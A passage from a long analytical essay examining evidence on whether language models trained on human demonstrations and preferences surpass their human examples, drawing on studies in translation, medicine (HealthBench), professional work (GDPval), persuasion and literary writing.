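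Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether RLHF was responsible for Instruct Davinci's performance, because they didn't know exactly how OpenAI had trained it. They list human feedback as one possible explanation, alongside better summaries in the training data and training on many different tasks.

### Translations that beat their references

In machine translation, too, *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu et al., 2024) pointed to cases where advanced models' translations were better than the human references, which makes those references poor targets for imitation.

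Xu and colleagues' alternative, as *InPars+* (2025) describes it, uses three translations of each source text: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by the model in training. An automatic metric scores them without treating the reference as correct, and the scores determine which translation the model should favour and which it should avoid. The method resembles DPO, which measures how far training has changed each answer's probability from the starting model's. Xu and colleagues replaced the starting model with a distribution that gives every translation the same probability, so it cancels out. The preference part of the loss is then

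$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the source text, $y_w$ the better translation, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference between them counts. A good reference can take the place of $y_w$, and a poor one that of $y_l$.

The resulting model, with 13 billion parameters, matched and sometimes surpassed GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions. This supports training on preferences when reference translations are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about human judgement because the preferences came from a metric. Some of the gain may also have come from imitating better translations, since the training examples included some from GPT-4, a stronger system.

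Human evaluations show how quickly the references lost their lead. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual competition. In some language pairs, annotators mark every error in the submitted translations and treat the human reference as one more competitor. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results:

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Share of reference segments with an error |
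|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 42% |
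| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Worse references don't seem to be the main reason, because the 2024 Spanish reference had errors in fewer segments than any other in the table, yet seven systems beat it. But raters and types of text change from year to year, and three language pairs are a small sample. A translator is also more likely to lose to at least one of more than a dozen systems than to any particular one, and the Japanese-to-Chinese reference still beat all but one.

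These judges were stricter than ordinary crowdworkers, who tend to favour literal machine translations over human ones that depart from the reference, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). WMT has since moved to professional translators who can read the source text.

Kim and colleagues cite WMT's 2024 and 2025 reports as evidence that language models can match or exceed human translation on standard tests. For seven of the 2025 language pairs, *In the Blind* (2026) took each paragraph's highest-rated translation, as judged by humans. These translations scored between 83 and 99 out of 100, which leaves little room for improvement on that scale. For the 2026 test, the same work built stand-in reference translations, 99% of which were unedited model output. It selected them with automatic metrics, so this doesn't show that the models beat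 human translators. But it does mean that the test's standard for machine translation comes mostly from models, whereas human translations used to set it.

WMT's rankings don't show whether a system overtook the references through pretraining on more text, imitation of a stronger model or preference training.

### What the human writers were given

The models' margins were generally smaller against people who had been paid and told what the judges wanted:

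| Human writers | Conditions | Share of comparisons the model won |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users summarising their own posts | Unpaid, no instructions from the researchers | 61% for the smaller RLHF model, about 65% for the larger after adjusting for length |
| Reddit users answering questions | Unpaid, no instructions from the researchers | 69% |
| Bai and colleagues' professional writers | Hired to write helpful, honest responses | 57% |
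| WebGPT's demonstrators | Hourly pay, about 15 minutes per answer, criteria like the judges' | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues' freelancers | $4 for 12 to 15 minutes, about 50 words | About half |

The models and tasks in the table differ, so it can't isolate the effect of pay, time or instructions. WebGPT comes closest because it compares the same system with both unpaid Reddit users and paid demonstrators, but the judges and their instructions changed too. Where the studies give a time, even the better-paid writers had about 15 minutes, far less than an expert might spend on an important piece of work.

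These comparisons give the most support to the fourth of Meta's five claims. WebGPT's contractors wrote and judged answers, and their judgements were good enough to pick out answers that people preferred to the contractors' own. Those preferences don't show whether the answers were better in ways the judges couldn't check. The comparisons also give good support to the claim that imitation teaches a model the faults of its examples, at least for faults that many of the examples share, as in the BBC summaries.

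Models can write better than the examples they were trained on. Pegasus and T5 beat their references by imitation alone, although those references were weak. There is good evidence that RLHF makes models better than human writers at summarizing Reddit posts, and suggestive evidence from WebGPT. The other studies either had no imitation-only model for comparison or had a winning model whose training was unknown.

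None of these studies tested whether a model can beat the best annotator, because they measured win rates against a group of writers. WebGPT's five busiest contractors supplied about half of its data, and one of them may usually beat the model even though the model's win rate against the whole group was 56%.

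## Do models outperform experts who take their time?

Since 2025, researchers have also compared models with physicians, lawyers, champion debaters and other professionals, some of whom had no time limit rather than about 15 minutes per answer. By 2026, the models usually did better on average. How much this shows about human limits depends on the experts' working conditions and who judged the results.

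### Physicians with a model's answer in hand

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests how well models reply in conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Most of the conversations are synthetic, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. A language model generated them from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from a dataset of common health searches.

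Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria for grading the next reply. If a user describes chest pain, for example, the rubric might award points for telling them to call an ambulance. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared the model's judgements with physicians' and found that they agreed about as well as physicians agree with each other.

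OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some on their own and some by trying to improve models' replies. The physicians who worked alone scored lowest. Physicians improved the replies of September 2024 models, but not those of o3 and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's models of April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the best OpenAI score on the whole test rose from 0.32, for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to 0.60, for o3. The strongest competitor, xAI's Grok 3, scored 0.54.

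The editing result is more informative than the low scores of physicians who worked alone. Physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, as OpenAI acknowledges, and one who writes three correct sentences loses points for everything she left out. A physician who edits a model's reply starts with a full answer in the right style. If she finds nothing wrong with it, she can leave it alone and get the same score as the model.

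Editing's failure to help is also surprising, because o3's replies had plenty of room for improvement on the rubric, which physicians had written. Physicians as a group knew what was missing, but the one editing a particular reply either didn't add it or removed something useful along with each thing she added. She may also have improved qualities that the rubric didn't cover. Experts often make demonstrations by correcting a model's draft, and the model then learns from the corrected version. This result weakens the case for that method, because by this measure the newer models would have learned nothing from the corrected drafts.

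There are two reasons for caution. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that outperformed the physicians, was also the grader, so it graded its own answers. *HealthBench from OpenAI*, a newsletter post that calls the test a huge development, notes that it had not been peer reviewed.

### Physicians with no time limit

Physicians worked under much better conditions for HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Each wrote replies only in their own specialty, with no time limit. They could use the internet and standard medical databases but not AI, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians.

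The 525 tasks came from more than 15,000 candidates. In about two thirds of the tasks, physicians were using a chatbot for ordinary work, and in the rest they were trying to expose its weaknesses. At least three physicians reviewed each task. This time the grader was GPT-5.4, which applied criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe advice. Long replies can influence automatic graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, so OpenAI subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, or about six points for a 4,000-character reply.

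GPT-5.4 competed both on its own and inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that adds tools such as a search of medical literature. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Type of task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
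| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Much of the 15-point overall lead comes from paperwork. Physicians and GPT-5.4 on its own both did worst on notes and letters, which physicians write every working day, but the same model scored almost 30 points higher on them inside the clinical product. This gain more likely came from tools and instructions that brought its documents closer to the rubrics' criteria than from greater medical knowledge. On advice about a patient's care, where medical judgement matters most, the product did not improve the model's score, and the lead over physicians was about eight points.

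Other companies' models scored closer to the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. So the leading general-purpose models of early 2026 ranged from somewhat better to somewhat worse than a specialist with unlimited time.

OpenAI deliberately over-represented difficult conversations by a factor of about 3.5. Physicians had rated difficulty by how OpenAI's models performed, so this choice made the tasks harder for those models and makes the overall win more impressive. On typical requests from ordinary work, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and physicians scored 55.7, while on difficult ones the two were statistically tied.

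The larger worry is again that an OpenAI model graded an OpenAI model on OpenAI's test. Two months later, the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) partly addressed this. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness, and found that the model missed warning signs less often. The result comes from a product announcement, and nobody outside the company has replicated it, but it suggests that automatic grading doesn't fully explain the models' lead.

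### Seven hours of professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from replies to whole pieces of work. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and mechanical engineers. Each had at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. OpenAI, where the team worked, says it paid the professionals well.

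The professionals built tasks from their real work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. In one, a concierge at a private golf club has to turn a set of notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to managing reservations. A task took a professional about seven hours on average, and some took weeks.

For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with models' work without being told which was which. They took more than an hour over each comparison. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding wasn't perfect, because some models' work had recognisable traits and Grok's occasionally included its name.

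In the October 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. When the team presented *GDPval* at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, the top model had reached about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These last figures are a developer's own, from a product launch, and deserve less weight than those in the published study.

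All these percentages count ties in the model's favour, so parity is somewhat above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good competitors would each score 60%. A score of 74% would still be above parity unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties. At 84.9%, graders preferred the professional's work outright only about one time in seven.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models only with each other, using a model as the grader. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, differences well within the margin of error. The benchmark sets its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, the leader should beat that model about 82% of the time. But no professional has a rating, so the ranking can't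 show whether any of these models beats one.

### Why the models lost and what the losses cost

In the 2025 study, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

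Many of these faults don't seem to come from a lack of expertise, since a professional would notice a page covered in black squares at a glance. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its work to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

An average can also hide errors serious enough to outweigh many good answers. The team had professionals grade how badly GPT-5 failed in the cases where it had lost to the human. They most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the failures bad or catastrophic, including around 3% in the catastrophic category, which covers errors like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new grader disagreed with the original one and preferred GPT-5's work.

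GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of the time, so catastrophic results made up at most 2% of its output. A professional's time for a task was worth $361 on average, while GPT-5 did the task for less than a dollar. If a company used GPT-5's work without checking it, and one piece in 55 was catastrophic, an average loss of about $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel the savings.

Checking the work reduces this risk but uses up most of the time saved. A professional took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work. The team estimated that if she reviewed GPT-5's attempt and did the task herself whenever it wasn't good enough, she would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, she would have been slower than working alone.

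Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, but the graders rated severity only for GPT-5's work, so we can't compare their rate with the model's. Similarly, physicians who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their work before OpenAI released it rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, but we can't tell from that figure whether a colleague's advice would have been better or worse.

### One expert's answer and the best expert's answer

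The medical tests and GDPval compare a model's answer with one expert's answer to the same request, then average the results over many requests. Like WebGPT's win rate, these averages don't show whether the model beats the best expert.

Suppose a model and five experts answer the same question, all six are equally good, and the quality of each one's answers varies from one occasion to the next. The model beats any particular expert half the time. But each of the six answers is equally likely to be the best, so the model loses to the best of the five expert answers five times in six, or about 83% of the time.

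The formula behind Elo ratings extends this to a model that is better than the experts. If the model wins a share $p$ of comparisons with single answers, its chance of having written a better answer than all of $k$ equally skilled experts is

$$\frac{w}{w + k}, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Model's win rate against one expert's answer | Against the best of five | Against the best of ten |
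|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 74% | 36% | 22% |
| 85% | 53% | 36% |

If the top GDPval result of about 74% consisted entirely of wins, the best of five professionals' attempts would beat the model nearly two times out of three. At a win rate of 85%, the model would be about level with the best of five. These figures overstate the model's performance because the published percentages include ties. But they also allow the model only one attempt, even though five attempts by a model cost less than five by professionals. If someone could reliably pick the best of the model's five attempts, it would regain its original advantage.

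Real experts also differ in skill. To find out whether any of them consistently beat the model, researchers have to estimate each expert's results separately, which takes many comparisons per person. The medical tests and GDPval didn't report results for each expert, but a study of persuasion did.

### Debaters, canvassers and the pace of conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

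The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to semi-finalists and champions of major international debating competitions. The best in each of the more skilled groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics by vote.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
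| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | Four days' notice, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up by giving 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI remained about four points ahead. Like the physicians who edited o3's replies, the debaters saw better work than their own but did not improve on it.

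Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters, which is below the AI's average of 13.9. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, because estimates based on a couple of dozen conversations are noisy. Without that adjustment, three people looked significantly better than the AI, but about 16 would be expected to by luck if all 318 people were exactly as good as the AI. This is the best evidence here that a model can beat even the best human in a group.

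The AI's advantage depended heavily on speed, however. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The human persuaders had weeks to prepare, but they had to write quickly and couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The experiment therefore can't show how the AI would do against a debater with an afternoon to write each message. That comparison matters more for training data, because annotators don't have someone waiting for their reply.

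The unrestricted AI wrote longer messages and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. So participants who changed their minds had not necessarily recognised a better argument.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per participant, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

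Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or the effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on donations.

### Where the experts keep an advantage

GDPval's results suggest that professionals did better on long tasks and vague requests. Models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues also rewrote the prompts at less than half the length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse on these shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

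The standard prompts in GDPval supply that context, and the tasks leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. The comparison doesn't credit a lawyer, for example, for finding out what her client wants. The high win rates of 2026 therefore apply to well-defined documents. They provide little evidence about the rest of a professional's job, or about fiction, where trained writers are the relevant experts.

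These results on long and vague tasks come from 2025 models, and later models may have improved. Results from September 2026 suggest that long computer tasks were still a weakness. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 complex tasks in software, science, hardware and other fields, which a model carries out by typing commands. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

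These scores are well short of perfect, but they don't show that people would do better, because neither result includes experts working under the same conditions. The scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 20 points less than its successor.

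## Does the claim hold for literary writing?

Meta's team defended their claim about writing by comparing annotators to people who can appreciate art without being artists. Literary prose is a hard test of that comparison, because trained and untrained readers can disagree sharply about which of two passages is better.

### Trained writers against three models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Marilynne Robinson. Three writers imitated each author. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the main American degree in creative writing, and several have since won fellowships or book contracts. They earned $75 for each passage of 200 to 450 words and had no time limit.

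Writers and models received the same brief, which contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. They had to write their own version of that passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from this brief alone.

The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the copy to turn the summary back into the excerpt. They left the passage used in the test out of the training data.

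Judges saw a human passage and a model's passage side by side, without knowing who had written which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three of the trained writers (never the one who had written the passage) and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The models won this share of pairs:

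| Judges and question | Models with the brief only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Trained writers, style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The lay readers' 56% could be chance, since it rests on 150 pairs. A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, removes most of that doubt by using 516 college-educated general readers. The paper's odds ratios imply that these readers chose the prompted models' passages for quality about 57% of the time and the fine-tuned models' passages 70% of the time. The paper also mentions a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages.

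In the same paper, the trained writers' change of mind looks smaller when judgements are counted one at a time. They chose the fine-tuned passages 58% of the time, which a majority vote of three would raise to about 62%.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Trained writers quoted particular lines and objected to prose that explained too much. Two of them independently criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux as too expository and preferred a version in which the narrator merely mentions that she didn't know what yogurt was.

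The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than the lay readers did. Their agreement on quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the lay readers. A reward model trained on these lay readers' choices would have rewarded prose that trained writers mostly rejected, and its training data would have been very inconsistent.

### What changed the experts' minds

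In the cleanest comparison, trained writers judging quality preferred GPT-4o in 12% of its pairs when it had only the brief, and its fine-tuned copies in 62% of theirs. This improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, without any training on preferences.

This result fits poorly with Meta's account. GPT-4o had already been through preference training when it won 12% of its pairs, and trained writers preferred its prose only after it learned from demonstrations. But the result is compatible with a ceiling. The demonstrations came from some of the most admired authors alive, so any ceiling they imposed was far above the level of ordinary annotators. The copies beat trained writers who had supplied none of the demonstrations, which doesn't show whether they matched the authors who had.

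It's less clear that fine-tuning worked because the books were excellent. It may have helped more by removing features typical of AI writing than by teaching good writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers tended to dislike the prompted passages that Pangram flagged most confidently, and the density of clichés accounted for about a sixth of that link. Training on more of an author's work made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the result.

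A useful control would have been another copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on competent but unremarkable published fiction. If trained writers had liked its passages just as much, then almost any edited human prose would be good enough for fine-tuning.

The comparison was also uneven, because fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as the brief contained. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their writers may not have been very good mimics. The brief supplied the events, so the experiment tested the prose of sentences and short passages, not invention or plot. Even experts can misjudge short extracts, and one writer realised afterwards that she had been "looking primarily for just readability".

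### Measuring predictability

Trained readers' complaints about cliché suggest that model prose is too predictable. The standard measure of this is perplexity. If a text has $N$ tokens and a model gives token $t_i$ the probability $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ after reading the ones before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

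A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models the beginnings of short stories from The New Yorker. Each model wrote a continuation exactly as long as the author's next sentence, and the same model then calculated the perplexity of both. The table shows how many times higher the author's perplexity was, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant:

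| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 3.90 | 8.82 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 3.47 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3.55 | 3.76 |
| Mistral-Small, 24 billion | 3.21 | 3.16 |

Most models resembled the first two, though the effect of instruction tuning shrank in larger models of the same family.

Some gap is inevitable, because a model nearly always gives higher probabilities to text it has just generated than to somebody else's. To cancel this advantage, Sui also measured how much more probable a continuation becomes once the model is given the story so far. By that measure, authors were still less predictable than every model tested. But instruction tuning widened the gap on the New Yorker stories in only seven of eleven models, so its effect is less clear than it appears from the perplexities.

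Unpredictability is also only weakly related to quality. An automatic judge trained on experts' preferences gave slightly higher scores to less predictable continuations, with average correlations of around 0.1 or less. For the New Yorker authors' own sentences, the correlation was almost zero. Making a model less predictable would probably do little for its prose unless something else made its surprising choices good.

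Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their assistant versions in another way. They had both continue the same human-written openings, then measured the length of the word sequences that the models' and humans' continuations shared with a large archive of text from before 2023. In fiction and four other kinds of writing, the human continuations overlapped most with the archive, followed by the pretrained models' and then the assistants'.

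The low overlap probably wasn't a sign of originality, because original writers don't usually all sound alike, and Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the pretrained models'. These figures also fit the suspicion, raised by the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, that training a model as an assistant adds a recognisable style and that training it on an author's books can remove most of that style.

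### Which stage of training narrows the prose?

It would be easy to blame preference training for all of this, but supervised fine-tuning contributes as well.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue 3,353 human stories, most of them from The New Yorker. They measured how far the topic moved from each sentence to the next. Human authors tend to stay on a topic and then jump to another, so the size of these moves varies. The size varied 8% less than in human writing in the pretrained model's continuations, 15% less after supervised fine-tuning, and about 22% less after preference training and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and the later stages therefore contributed about equally to the reduction, although the prompt format also changed at the supervised fine-tuning step.

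Neutral sentences also replaced ones expressing conflict or surprise. Variation fell most in continuations of the New Yorker stories. By the end of training, the model had lost over 90% of the difference in style between its continuations of amateur and professional stories.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of a smaller Olmo model, called Think and Instruct, which had been through the same stages with different data. Each wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes as a share of the pretrained model's variety were:

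| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Think learned from examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The researchers suggest that this narrow data caused Think's larger early loss. Because models had written so many of the examples, the table doesn't show what varied human demonstrations would do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently reduce variety, and that it can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its target data.

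### One story and sixteen stories

Karouzos and colleagues compared short stories that a pretrained model and its fully trained versions wrote in response to prompts. A model acting as judge preferred the trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time, but those stories were less varied. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as one, the pretrained model's sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the trained versions' amounted to about 2.6.

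Someone who asks for one story gets a better one, but an editor who reads all sixteen would notice the same few stories recurring. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which plot elements recurred across a model's stories while people's plots were rarely recreated. Comparisons of single passages can't reveal this repetition. In the imitation study, each fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o supplied only one passage, so readers couldn't tell whether a second would have used the same tricks.

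The 97% should be discounted somewhat because the judge was a model. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found stories by people and models largely indistinguishable in quality, while a model judge strongly favoured the models' stories. But that judge was comparing models with people, and pretrained models often ramble, so most of the improvement is probably real.

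Did the lost variety include good stories? Suppose the quality of a pretrained model's stories has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the mean to 1 but halves the spread. The trained model then wins about 81% of single comparisons, but its advantage disappears among the very best stories:

| Stories drawn from each model | Average quality of the pretrained model's best | Average quality of the trained model's best |
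|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |

In this example, training raises typical quality and makes exceptional stories rarer. But that result depends on the improvement being fairly small. If the trained model won 97% of comparisons and the spread in quality were still halved, the pretrained model's best story would overtake the trained model's best only after each had written about 50,000 stories.

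Training a model as an assistant raises typical quality and reduces variety, but these studies don't establish that the missing stories were good. Karouzos and colleagues could tell how much of the lost variety was mistakes and how much was good answers only on tasks with automatic checks, and the balance varied widely by task. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained in a test of following instructions, compared with 38% in one programming test. To settle the question for fiction, expert readers would have to compare the best of many stories from each model.

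### Llama 2's creative answers

Meta's team got a more encouraging result when it tested successive versions of Llama 2-Chat on ten creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and ten factual ones, drawing 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, the model gave nearly the same answer to a factual question each time, even at high temperatures. But raising the temperature made its answers to creative prompts more varied, much as it had before RLHF.

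The measure of variety, Self-BLEU, checks how many short sequences of words each answer shares with the others. Twenty-five poems that all compare the sea to a patient mother would score as varied if each used different words.

This blind spot matters because, on the story prompts, the Think version's wording became more varied after training (from 0.23 to 0.80) while its meaning became less varied (from 0.54 to 0.20). Llama 2-Chat may have behaved differently, but Meta's result can't rule out the same pattern. Meta's comparison also started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it would have missed any variety lost at that stage. Meta's finding shows that RLHF affects factual and creative answers differently, but it doesn't show that the model kept its range of ideas.

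### Writing that the best authors would not produce

Meta's most ambitious suggestion was that a model might take its writing in directions that even the best annotators would not. For this to be true of literature, a model's work would have to do something that the best living authors would not have done. Expert readers who didn't know the source would also have to rate it at least as highly as new work by those authors, who would be free to write what they chose and take as long as they needed.

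Researchers could measure the first by commissioning unpublished stories, which readers wouldn't recognise, and asking readers to judge them. Including several stories by each author and each model would expose repetition. The second is harder to measure because fiction has no final score. AlphaGo Zero's victories showed that its unfamiliar variations worked. The nearest equivalent in fiction might be a technique that good writers adopt after first seeing it in a model's work.

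No study seems to have tested either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the authors' own passages out of their quality comparisons because readers might have known them or found them online. In their style comparisons, the winning passage was the one closest to what the author had already written, which is nearly the opposite of a new trajectory.

One earlier comparison did include professional authors' own stories. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, professional writers applied a set of creativity tests in 2024, and models' stories passed three to ten times fewer tests than the authors' stories. Models stronger than those of 2024, or models fine-tuned on great books, might do much better.

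## Does a preferred answer have to be a better one?

Meta's team argued that annotators can judge answers they could not have written, just as someone who can't paint may still see that one portrait is better than another. The comparison suits some kinds of writing well, such as poetry. Whatever makes a portrait good or bad is on the canvas, and a reader of a poem likewise has the whole poem in front of her.

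Even then, it matters who is judging. Trained writers rejected most of the prompted models' literary imitations, while lay readers slightly favoured them. The comparison with art therefore supports hiring skilled critics more than it supports asking whoever is available.

A preferred answer is not necessarily a better one when quality depends on something outside the text, such as the correct dose of a medicine. If an annotator doesn't look up the dose, training on her choices will improve how answers read. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on how strongly reading well correlates with accuracy, and on whether that correlation holds once a model trains on her choices.

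### Approval without accuracy

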